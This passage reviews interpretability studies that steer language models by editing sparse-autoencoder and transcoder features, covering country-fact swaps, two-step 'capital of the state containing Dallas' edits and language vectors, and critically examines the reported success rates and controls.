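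5. Ablate each component in turn and measure how far the model's output shifts, using KL divergence. Usually only two or three components have a large effect.
6. Choose a component for each country and each relation, and keep only the features that appear in it for every relation or every country.

The second step compares where in the prompt features are active. A China feature in layer 5 and another in layer 6 should both be active at the word "China" and quiet elsewhere, so their correlation is close to 1. But in a short prompt, any two features that are active only at that word will correlate just as well, whatever they represent, so the ablation test in step 5 is needed to show which groups affect the answer.

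The third step removes features that are too general to interpret, although ablating them in preliminary tests made the output incoherent.

Choosing the components took some judgement, because Deng and colleagues found that many of Neuronpedia's feature labels, which are written by another language model, were unreliable. None of the influential components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, while some components for "beautiful" contained features labelled as being about Scotland. For countries, the researchers relied on the model's answers after each ablation. Without the China component, the most likely answers to the question about China's capital were "Madrid" at 39%, "Warsaw" at 10% and "Rome" at 9.5%, which are all capitals of other countries. Without the capital component, "Beijing" fell from 97% to 6.4%, and "China" was slightly more likely.

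The currency component had much less influence. When the researchers ablated it, "Yuan" was still the most likely answer about China's currency, though its probability fell from 80% to 59%. A component can thus help steer the model toward a relation even if the model can mostly answer without it.

The components changed little from prompt to prompt. The China component from the question about its capital was identical to the one from the question about its currency. Eight of the ten country components start in the first layer. China's component spans nearly all the layers, while Nigeria's is concentrated in the early and middle ones. Most relation components cover only the last quarter to half of the network.

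### How this differs from adding one vector

For the steering tests, the researchers switched to a plain question with no worked examples and a two-word limit on the answer. They set the features of the in-prompt component to zero and raised each feature of the target component by a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activation. In the notation used for sparse autoencoders above, the new state at each affected layer is

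h′ = ĥ − Σ z(i)d(i) + α Σ M(j)d(j)

Here ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the state. The first sum runs over the in-prompt features at that layer, whose current activations are z(i), and the second runs over the target features, whose highest recorded activations are M(j). The steering strength α is a fraction of the recorded maximum, so 0.1 means 10%.

The strength scales only the second sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a China feature is active at 40 and a Nigeria feature has a recorded maximum of 60. At a strength of 0.1, the intervention removes all 40 units of the China direction and adds 6 units of the Nigeria direction. If another wording of the question activates the China feature at only 25, the intervention removes 25. A fixed steering vector would still subtract 40, leaving the state 15 units below zero in the China direction.

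The intervention also acts at many layers. If the early layers pass on less information about China, the China features in later layers may be weaker by the time the researchers ablate them. A single vector changes the country only once, so any later layer that can still get "China" from the prompt may restore the original answer. Repeating the change makes that less likely, but it also makes it harder to tell from the experiment where the model stores or uses the fact.

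### Success rates for the three tasks

A trial counts as a success if the reply, which is at most five tokens long, contains an accepted answer. The table gives the average success rates that Deng and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

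The rates for country facts come from 270 trials that changed only the country, 60 that changed only the relation and 540 that changed both. Steering toward capitals succeeded most often, in 98% of trials when only the country changed and in every trial when the relation or both changed. Steering toward currencies succeeded least often, in 93% of trials when only the country changed, 85% when only the relation changed and 77% when both changed.

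Token probabilities show a similar difference. When the researchers steered questions about China's currency and language toward its capital, "Beijing" reached 97% and 96%. When they steered questions about its capital and language toward its currency, "Yuan" reached only 13% and 12%. Part of the remaining probability went to other correct forms, such as "RMB", but the currency component still had a much weaker effect.

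To test whether a whole component was necessary, the researchers repeated the country task with only one feature for each country and relation, choosing the feature whose ablation changed the output most. Success fell to 83% for changing the country, 83% for changing the relation and 75% for changing both, so single well-chosen features still worked in most cases. The researchers conclude that the model spreads a concept over a group of features. This is plausible, but the study describes no separate search for the best strength in the single-feature test. One feature in one layer may need a larger increase than a group spread over many layers, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of using the group.

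The results also depend on the type of feature. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they learn to reproduce what a feedforward layer computes from its input. The researchers changed the language of a translation in 98% of trials with sparse autoencoders, but in only 27% with transcoders for the same model. The transcoder trials used a looser correlation threshold of 0.7 and no filter for common features. The researchers attribute some of this gap to information that the transcoders failed to capture. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all of the most active transcoder features without changing the answer.

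### A narrow range of strengths

Deng and colleagues tried 20 strengths from 0.05 to 1. This table gives the success rates at nine of them.

| Strength | Change the country | Change the country's relation | Change the word to translate | Change the language of translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
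| 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Country steering works best at a strength of 0.10 and loses almost half its success rate by 0.20. Relation steering needs a higher strength but tolerates a wider range, with success rates of at least 0.92 from 0.40 to 0.50. This may be because a country component runs through most of the network and adds its features repeatedly, while a relation component acts only in the later layers. Deng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by raising the country features in fewer layers.

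For words, the best strength was 0.05, the lowest tested, and the rate was already falling at 0.10. A strength between 0 and 0.05 might have worked better, so the highest rate possible with the word components may be above 75%. The 48% for verbs may be an underestimate for the same reason.

To change the country and the relation together, the researchers tried nine pairs of strengths close to the best individual values. The highest rate, 0.90, came from strengths of 0.15 for the country and 0.45 for the relation, and the lowest, 0.74, from 0.05 and 0.35. The best pair was again at the edge of the tested range, this time the upper edge.

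### Targets that resisted

Changing both the country and the relation succeeded in 90% of trials, close to the 89% (0.96 × 0.93) expected if the two changes failed independently. On average, the two changes seem to combine without difficulty, but the results vary widely between individual targets.

The next table compares Gemma 2 2B with the 9-billion-parameter version. The first two columns of results are for changing only the country, with 27 prompts for each target. The other columns are for changing both the country and the relation, with 18 prompts for each target. Those columns omit capitals because every target had a rate of 1.00 in both models. Language has a single column because its rates were also the same in both models.

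| Target | Country only, 2B | Country only, 9B | Both, to currency, 2B | Both, to currency, 9B | Both, to language, 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Japan | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Nigeria | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poland | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
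| Russia | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Spain | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| United Kingdom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| United States | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Japan's currency is the clearest case of two components that work separately but usually fail together. In the smaller model, changing only the country to Japan succeeded on all 27 prompts, nine of which asked about currency. Changing only the relation to currency succeeded on 17 of 20 prompts. Changing both produced an accepted name for the yen on only 4 of 18 prompts.

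One possible cause is the steering strength. Changing both the country and the relation used a strength of 0.15 for the country. At that strength, the success rate for changing only the country had dropped from 0.96 to 0.84, so the setting with the best average may have been too strong for Japan. Tuning the strengths separately for each target would test this, but the researchers used one pair of strengths for all 30 combinations of country and relation.

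Several of the low rates are exactly 0.50, or 9 of 18. For each target, the 18 original prompts are split evenly between the other two relations. Steering toward China's language would therefore have a rate of 0.50 if it always worked from questions about capitals and never from questions about currencies, or the reverse. The published tables don't split the results by original relation, so this is only a possibility. It would be worth checking, because a failure to remove one particular relation is a different problem from a weak China component.

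The larger model had a higher rate than the smaller one for Japan's currency (13 of 18) and Nigeria's (18 of 18), but a lower rate for Russia's (2 of 18, down from 9). Its averages were close to the smaller model's, at 93% for changing the country, 97% for changing the relation and 92% for changing both. The hardest relation also differed between the models. When only the relation was changed, the larger model had its lowest rate on capitals, at 90%, and reached 100% on the other two relations.

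Both models answered the unsteered questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why Russia's currency became harder to reach. The cause could be any of the autoencoders or components, which differ between the models. But China's language and Poland's currency had the same low rates in both. The two models come from one family and are small by current standards, so these results don't indicate which facts would be hard to steer in the largest models.

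Small changes in the settings can make a successful target fail. In the earlier version of the study, the correct answer was the most likely first token in all six examples that replaced China with Nigeria and also changed the relation. In the later version, the most likely first token was wrong in two of the six. One was the "Lagos" reply. The other steered from China's capital to Nigeria's currency, and "Nigeria" rose from 28% to 43%, overtaking "Naira", which fell from 34% to 30%.

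### What the model says when steering fails

Deng and colleagues sorted the failures by what the reply contained. The table gives their counts for country facts.

| Reply | Country changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended relation, but for a third country | 14 | 0 | 54 |
| Intended relation, but for the country in the prompt | 6 | – | 8 |
| Original answer | – | 2 | – |
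| Otherwise related to the target | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Otherwise related to the prompt | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Irrelevant or nonsense | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 92 |

Most replies gave the right kind of fact for the wrong country. This fits the ablation results, in which removing China made the model name Madrid, Warsaw or Rome. If the target features are too weak, or push the model in a slightly wrong direction, the model is still answering a question about a capital or a currency, but it gives some other country's.

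The failure totals don't agree with the success rates. Rates of 96%, 93% and 90% correspond to 12, 4 and 54 failures, but the totals are 24, 5 and 92, which would give rates of 91%, 92% and 83%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers sorted the failures before they finished adding correct answers to their lists, but they don't mention the difference. The counts for translation and verbs are also slightly higher than the rates would give. The breakdown still shows how steering goes wrong, but some of the replies in it may have counted as successes in the final results.

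Translation failures were mostly near misses too. The researchers could change the language almost every time, but their success rate for changing the word ranged from 47% for "fish" and "here" to 100% for "love" and "learn". When they tried to change both, they succeeded in only 6 of the 60 trials with "fish" as the target word.

Ablating "fish" also left some of the model's associations with it in place. Steering from "fish" toward other words often produced translations of "sea", "river" or "boat". The model gave the Spanish and German words for "sea" when the target was "here", and the Spanish word for "river", something that runs, when the target was "run". Other features related to water presumably stayed active and mixed with the target. Some replies counted as wrong only under a strict rule, such as "à pied", French for "on foot", when the target was "run".

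### Synonyms, antonyms and the past tense

When the researchers changed only the relation in the verb task, the method succeeded 81% of the time for first letters, 31% for capitalisation, and never for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. They sorted 127 of the failures and found that 98 were nonsense.

A poor choice of strength explains little of this. When Deng and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each relation, capitalisation improved to 50% and first letters to 87.5%, but the past tense succeeded in only one of 32 trials (3.1%), and synonyms and antonyms stayed at zero.

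They attribute this to these relations having no fixed group of answers to promote. A currency component can raise the probability of currency names in general, and the country component then determines which one. Almost any word can be a synonym of some other word, so a synonym component has no comparable set of tokens to promote. They suggest that a dedicated group of features for the past tense would be inefficient, because the ending applies to every verb. They think attention heads handle such relations better, and point out that Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which come from attention heads, work for antonyms and the past tense.

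This can't be the whole explanation. The autoencoders take the residual stream as input, which already contains everything the attention heads have added, so features for these relations could exist there. The filter for common features may have removed them. A feature that responds to past-tense verbs in general would probably be active on more than 1% of ordinary text, which is enough for the filter to remove it. Running the verb task without the filter would test this.

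Other components seem to represent something narrower or broader than their names suggest. Steering toward the past tense of "sink" gave "sought" when the original verb was "break" and "slid" when it was "hide", so the component for "sink" may partly represent words that start with "s". Steering toward capitalisation often produced phrases such as "The Past Tense Of The Word", so that component apparently changed the style of the text instead of applying an operation to the verb. Steering from the antonym of "break" to the capitalised form of "include" produced "Exclude", the capitalised antonym of "include".

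Even the success with first letters is hard to interpret. When both the verb and the relation changed, the overall success rate was 19%, and about four-fifths of the successes involved first letters. But the rate was still 15% to 16% when the researchers ablated the original verb and raised the relation features without raising the target verb's features. In translation, by contrast, leaving out the target word's features cut success from 64% to 1%.

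The likely reason is how the researchers chose components for verbs. They used components from each specific prompt because these worked better than only the features that a relation shared across all verbs. The "first letter" features for "break" therefore came from a prompt that contained "break", and could have encoded the letter B. If so, these trials show that the features can reproduce an answer, but not that the model combined a separate verb and relation to get it.

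### How the choices affect the country results

The country components don't have this problem, since they contain only features shared across relations. But the researchers made other choices that could have raised the success rates. They picked some components by hand, and report that different choices worked best on different tasks. They also chose the steering strengths using the same prompts they used for scoring.

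The choice of strength probably had a limited effect on the average for changing the country. The neighbouring strengths still gave 0.87 and 0.84, so the peak of 0.96 isn't an isolated lucky result. The best strength could easily differ for ten other countries, though, and the curve falls steeply enough for that to matter. The effect of choosing components by hand is harder to estimate, because the study gives no results for the rejected candidates. The steering questions were worded differently from the prompts that supplied the features, which tests whether the components transfer to new wording, but they used the same countries. A stronger test would fix the rules and strengths on five countries and score the other five.

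The shared answers, "English" and the euro, make six of the ten targets slightly easier than the other four. For each of the six, 2 of the 27 prompts (7.4%) would count as successes without steering. If both of those prompts were successes for Spain, its success rate on the other 25 was 76% (19 of 25), compared with 78% on all 27.

When both country and relation change, the same overlap can cause a different failure to be counted as a success. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the United States and the target is the language of the United Kingdom. If steering changes only the relation, the model answers "English", which is scored as correct even though the country hasn't changed. This can happen on 4 of the 18 prompts for each of six targets, or 24 of the 540 trials. That can't account for the average of 90%, but the perfect scores for English in the table deserve less weight than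 the perfect scores for capitals.

A larger gap is the missing success rate for ablation alone. When the China component was removed and nothing was added in its place, the most likely answers were "Madrid" for the capital, "Euro" for the currency and "Spanish" for the language, all of which are correct for Spain. Steering from China to Spain could therefore produce the right answers even if the Spain component had no effect, and "Euro" would also count as correct for France and Germany.

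Nigeria is a better test because neither "Abuja" nor "Naira" was among the five most likely answers after the China ablation. Raising the Nigeria features increased the probabilities of these answers to 87% and 75%. This is good evidence that the target features supply the new country. For Spain and other common answers, the researchers would need to run the same trials with the strength set to zero.

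### Relation swaps with trained features

Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn their features without being told which concepts to represent, so Deng and colleagues had to search for groups. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead trained an autoencoder with one feature reserved for each relation. They used GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on the biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

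The autoencoder had 10,000 free features and six reserved ones. After training it to reconstruct the model's states, the researchers continued with three added objectives:

- The reserved feature for the relation in the question should be more active than the other five.
- The reserved features should not correlate with the free ones.
- The active reserved feature should help predict the first token of the answer.

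Swapping a relation means adding the direction v of another reserved feature to the state, h′ = h + αv, as in ordinary steering. For example, the direction for "university" is added when the question is about a person's birth date. The swap succeeds only if the model names the university the person attended. The main description of the method leaves the original relation in place, but an appendix also describes setting that relation's feature to zero and passing on the autoencoder's reconstruction. It isn't entirely clear which procedure produced each result.

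At layer 6 of 12, the success rate was 54% at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. The abstract gives 94.8%, but the detailed results support 85%, since there were 154 failures in about 1,000 swaps at a strength of 2 in the error analysis. At layer 0, the best rate was 4%.

Without either of the first two added objectives, success fell to about 5%. Without the third, it still reached 72%, but only at a strength of 100 instead of 2.

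The failures resemble those in the country experiments. At a strength of 2, 75.3% of the failed swaps gave the right type of answer for the wrong person, and at a strength of 10, the right type appeared in 83.0% of failures. In one swap at a strength of 10, a question about a man's college produced "Geography" when his major was physical therapy. Across all replies, including the successes, the share with the right type fell from about 96% at a strength of 2 to 87% at 10, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger steering moves the model to the intended type more reliably. They based that conclusion on the increase among failures, which occurred only because many swaps that had given the exact answer at the lower strength gave another answer of the same type at the higher one.

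The rate of 85% isn't directly comparable with the 93% that Deng and colleagues report for changing a relation. The biographies draw on 341 universities and 101 majors, so a lucky guess is much less likely than among ten countries that share languages and currencies. But the biographies are also simpler than ordinary text, and the autoencoder's training specified which six relations to separate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between relations and features comes from this training and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the facts. They also report the result for the best of 12 steering strengths, chosen on the same questions used for scoring.

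A feature that identifies a relation perfectly may still give little control over the answer. Yang and colleagues trained another GPT-2 on questions with two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of Barbara's mentor?", and trained an autoencoder with 20 reserved features. The correct feature was the most active at both steps in every case, but swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, compared with at most about 2.7% for an ordinary autoencoder. They suggest that changing one position in one layer isn't enough, because attention heads in later layers can still read the original relation from the rest of the prompt.

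## Changing a fact the model reaches in two steps

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't name the state, so a model that reaches "Austin" by reasoning has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. An experimenter who wants "Sacramento" can replace the city (Dallas with Oakland), the state (Texas with California) or the answer. All three changes produce "Sacramento" if they work, but replacing the state is the best test of whether the model goes through Texas, because a model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would still answer "Austin".

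### The original demonstration

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the feedforward layers at that layer and later ones (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). The researchers then computed an attribution graph for each prompt, which maps how strongly the active features contribute to each other and to the answer. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it.

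Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five experiments that replaced Texas with another place. Each set the Texas features to −2 times their original activation and turned on features from a similar prompt about the new place. All five changed the top answer as intended. Without steering, "Austin" had a probability of 98%.

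| City in the prompt that supplied the features | Replacement for Texas | Strength of the new features | New top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three replacements that weren't US states needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because the features for those places fit less naturally into a computation about states. "Sacramento" is the least impressive of the five answers, because suppressing the Dallas features without adding any others gave "Albany" 34% and "Sacramento" 33%. The model is much less likely to produce "Victoria" or "Constantinople" by accident.

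The researchers chose these examples from their successes, and they say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The five swaps are good evidence that this model has a route through the state, but they can't show how often such swaps work.

### Which token carries the state

Later experiments on open models located the step more precisely. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, edited Gemma 3 4B at a single token and layer with the formula

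h′ = h − (h · o)o + s|h · o|n

where o and n are directions of length 1 for the old word (Texas) and the new one (California), and s is the strength. If the state at the Dallas token contains 3 units of the Texas direction and s is 4, the edit removes those 3 units and adds 12 of the California direction. The researchers derived each direction from the average effect of small changes at that layer on the model's output.

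At layer 21, this edit changed the answer from "Austin" at 92% to "Sacramento" at 89%. Across the two-step questions about states and countries, swaps at the city token redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time. The state or country was also readable at the last token of the prompt, but the model didn't use it there.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found the same split in Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about the capital of the country where a city is located. At the city token, replacing only the part of the state that represented the country redirected the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part. At the last token, a classifier could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward, yet even replacing the whole state there had no effect. An edit made where the intermediate fact is easiest to read can therefore do nothing.

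The model may also reach the answer in other ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, set a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. The remaining probability of "Austin" is consistent with a shortcut like the one in Claude, although the group may have missed some of the neurons that represent Texas.

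### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended the Dallas example to all 50 states on Gemma 2 2B. They used one city from each state and tried to steer each state's prompt toward every other state's capital, for a total of 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs. The public cross-layer transcoder for this model has about 2.5 million features. Even after the researchers dropped the least influential ones, the graph for the Dallas prompt contained 1,182, so sorting the features for all 50 states by hand would have been impractical.

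Their method sorts features by how they respond to a few additional prompts. A language model writes four or five of these probe prompts for each original prompt, with similar grammar but different content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers record where each feature is most active in each probe, and fixed rules then assign it one of four roles:

- A dictionary feature peaks on the same content word, such as "Texas", in at least 80% of the probes.
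- A concept feature peaks on several related content words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt without a clear peak.
- A "say X" feature peaks on words like "is" or "the" shortly before a particular content word, and belongs to layer 7 or later.

A single prompt can give the wrong idea of what a feature does. One feature in layer 20 was active only at "is" on the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. On the probes it was also active at "the" and "as", always just before "capital", and it was labelled "say capital" under the rules.

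Features with the same role and name form a group. For Dallas, the method placed 458 of the 1,182 features in eight groups: Dallas, Texas, Austin, capital, state, say Texas, say Austin and say capital.

### The swap and its two scores

Suppose the prompt is about Dallas and the target is "Sacramento". The method adds this quantity to the residual stream:

−2 Σ a(i)d(i) + M Σ a(j)d(j)

The first sum runs over the chosen features from the Dallas prompt and the second over the corresponding features from the Oakland prompt. A feature's original activation is a, its decoder vector is d, and M is the steering strength, normally 20. Each feature writes to several later layers, so the method repeats the addition at each of them. The model's attention can change in response.

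The features can come from the city, the state, the capital or any combination of them. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations for every pair and scored the results in two ways. A hit means the target's first token appears among the ten tokens the model generates. An appendix describes a looser rule that also accepts any word of the target with at least three letters, apart from a few generic words such as "city". Under that rule, "Lake" could count as a hit for Salt Lake City. The controls used the same rule, so it probably explains little of the difference between them and the labelled groups.

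The other score is the target's largest lead over its rivals:

margin = max over the ten positions of (logit of the target − highest logit of any other answer in the set)

A positive margin means the target ranked above the other 49 capitals at some point, but a token that isn't a capital could still have ranked higher. One swap from Utah to Iowa had a margin of 14.0, yet the model never named Des Moines.

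### Results in four domains

The researchers also tested three smaller sets of two-step questions. The answers were the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's artist.

They compared the labelled groups with two controls. The random control uses the same number of features from each layer, drawn from outside the relevant groups. The influence-matched control takes the most influential features in each graph, regardless of label, until their total influence equals that of the labelled set. Each cell gives the hit rate, followed by the average margin.

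| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8%, +6.15 | 0.7%, −1.23 | 4.2%, −1.92 |
| Books | 90 | 77.8%, +10.38 | 0.0%, +0.19 | 4.4%, +1.57 |
| Products | 132 | 41.7%, +5.42 | 7.6%, +1.17 | 1.1%, +0.63 |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9%, +3.45 | 1.1%, +1.27 | 7.1%, +0.16 |

For states and books, the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for paintings is much weaker, because the influence-matched control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, the labelled groups scored 16.1% against 7.1% for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For products, the published counts fit a comparison on 90 pairs instead of the 132 listed, with a labelled rate of 50.0%. The pairs in each of the three small sets also reuse the same 10 or 12 items, so they aren't independent tests.

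The disappearance of the original answer, such as "Austin", is poor evidence that an intervention has found the right features, because random features often remove it too. At the default settings, random features removed the original capital in 83.4% of the state swaps, compared with 92.8% for labelled features. In the other three domains, random features removed the original answer more often than labelled ones did.

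### How much the score owes to repeated attempts

The 72.8% rate is the share of pairs for which at least one attempt worked. Birardi and Paulo took the best of the seven combinations for each pair. If that failed, they tried up to seven strengths from 0.1 to 20, stopping at the first success, and then up to six more near the point where the output began to change sharply. The next table separates the effects of these choices.

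| Procedure | State capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields, strength 20 | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| Best single combination for the whole domain | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| Best of seven combinations for each pair | 69.8% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| Best of seven, then a search over strengths | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |

For states, choosing the combination separately for each pair added 26 percentage points to the rate for the best fixed combination, while the strength search added only 3. Anyone using one combination for every pair should expect a rate closer to 43.6%, and even that is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best combination using the same pairs they scored.

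The best fixed combination for states was changing the state and the capital together, which worked in 43.6% of pairs. The capital features can push the answer directly, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model goes through the state. Changing the state alone, which is closest to what Lindsey and colleagues did, worked in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 19.8% for the capital alone and 8.3% for the city alone. These rates are much lower than the 92% to 98% that Zahedi and colleagues report for swaps at the city token, but they used a different model and method and tested only questions that the model answered correctly.

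Adding the city features to the best combination lowered its success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. For books, adding the character features lowered it from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city and character features encode the model's input, while the others encode the output it should produce. A strength of 20 may also have been too high for the larger sets of features. In a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma that used all three fields, the model began with a fragment of code at a strength of 20 but gave the target at a strength of 5.

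To make the random control fairer, the researchers gave it the same strength search and took the best of three random sets for each pair. Its rate for states was still 0.7%, so searching over strengths can't explain the main result. The labelled method chose from seven combinations instead of three sets, but this probably matters little for states, because seven random sets would reach about 1.6% if each had the same independent chance of success. For products, the same calculation gives about 17%, a larger share of the labelled rate of 41.7%.

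The published rates for random sets aren't fully consistent. One table gives 4.6% for single random sets on states before any search, and another gives 0.20%. The higher figure can't be right under the same scoring rule, because the best of three sets can't score below their average. Either figure would leave a large gap.

The researchers also searched over strengths for the influence-matched control, but they tried only one set of features per pair. Their more detailed study of Dallas suggests that this put the control at a serious disadvantage.

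### Automatic groups compared with human labels

A Neuronpedia user had sorted about 22 features from the Dallas graph into five groups by hand. Birardi and Paulo used these groups to steer prompts about the other 49 states toward "Austin", then repeated the test with their automatic groups. With either set of groups, they could use any of the seven combinations and the strength search.

Steering with the automatic groups succeeded from 40 of the 49 original states, and steering with the human groups succeeded from 38, so the automatic labels were about as good as the human ones for this target. Steering with the human groups used far fewer features, raising an average of 4 per attempt compared with 96.5. Both tests used automatic groups to suppress the original state, so only the target labels differed.

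Without labels, the 100 most influential Dallas features succeeded from only 6 states, and the top 200 from only 1. But in an earlier version of the test, the researchers had used the automatic labels to divide these same features into city, state and capital groups, and tried the seven combinations of these groups. The success rate was then 69% for the top 100 and 82% for the top 200, the same rate as the full automatic method's 40 of 49. For this target, most of the labelled method's advantage over the influence control therefore came from being able to try different subsets.

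The labels still mattered, because they determined which subsets the researchers could try. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human-selected features and again allowed seven combinations and a strength search, none of the 49 swaps worked. This is good evidence that repeated attempts alone aren't enough, although the shuffled sets also had less total influence than the correctly labelled ones. A better control would randomly divide the most influential features into three groups and try all seven combinations of the groups.

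### Capitals that are hard to reach

Birardi and Paulo plot all the state swaps in a grid, with the original state on one axis and the target on the other. Successes and failures form stripes along the target axis, so the result depends more on the target than on the original state. The best combination of fields also tends to be the same for a given target. This suggests that a fairer way to use the seven combinations would be to choose one for each target using half of the original states and score it on the other half.

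Steering works when Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska is the original state, but rarely when one of them is the target. For example, it is easy to stop the model from giving Vermont's capital when the prompt asks for it, but hard to make it say "Montpelier" when the prompt is about Texas. Some asymmetry is expected, because even random features can suppress an answer, while producing a particular answer requires features that represent it.

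Birardi and Paulo think these five capitals are hard targets because Gemma gives them a low probability without steering, and often ranks another answer first. This is plausible, because if Gemma doesn't complete Vermont's own prompt with "Montpelier", the features taken from that prompt may not contain the answer. But Birardi and Paulo don't compare the capitals' starting probabilities with their success rates, so the strength of the relationship is unknown. A modest starting probability isn't always an obstacle, because "Austin" had only 30% on its own prompt and still worked as a target from 40 states.

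Some of their failed swaps suggest a different cause. When they steered from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, another city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, and changing the strength didn't help. They conclude that the Kansas features represented the state's cities in general. The features for New Hampshire could have the same fault even if Gemma knows that the state's capital is Concord. Repeating the test with only the capitals Gemma gets right would help separate the two explanations. If lack of knowledge is the main cause, the remaining targets should all be fairly easy to reach.

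The five hard targets also account for only part of the failures. They are the target in 245 pairs, but about 666 swaps failed. Even if every swap toward these five capitals failed, more than 400 of the failures would be swaps toward the other 45.

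## Changing the language or country of a longer answer

A scorer can check a one-word answer such as "Montpelier" against a list, but scoring a longer reply takes at least two measurements, one of whether the intended change happened and one of whether the reply still answers the question in readable text. A longer reply can make the intended change and still be useless. A model steered toward French may write French that ignores the question, or translate a sentence correctly and then fill the rest of the reply with repeated digits. A model steered toward Nigeria may mention Lagos in a paragraph that makes no sense.

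Longer replies also make it easier to confuse the language of an answer with the country whose facts it gives. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange", which is typical of American pumpkins. When the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green, it answered "green". The model could give the Japanese fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

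### Language vectors from parallel sentences

Researchers often build a language vector from parallel sentences, which are translations of the same text. Suppose that the state for a sentence with meaning c in language L is roughly the sum of two parts:

h(c, L) ≈ m(c) + g(L)

The average difference over N sentences in French and English is then

v = (1/N) Σ [h(c(i), French) − h(c(i), English)] ≈ g(French) − g(English)

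The translations share their meanings, so these cancel, as shared content does in any difference of means.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested this assumption on capital cities. They blended the states from the same question in two languages, such as Dutch and English questions about Canada's capital:

α h(Dutch question) + (1 − α) h(English question) ≈ m(Ottawa) + α g(Dutch) + (1 − α) g(English)

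If the sum holds, every blend contains all of "Ottawa", and only the mix of languages varies. The blends' accuracy generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed, with a bias toward English. This is good evidence that a model can change the wording of a fact without changing the fact.

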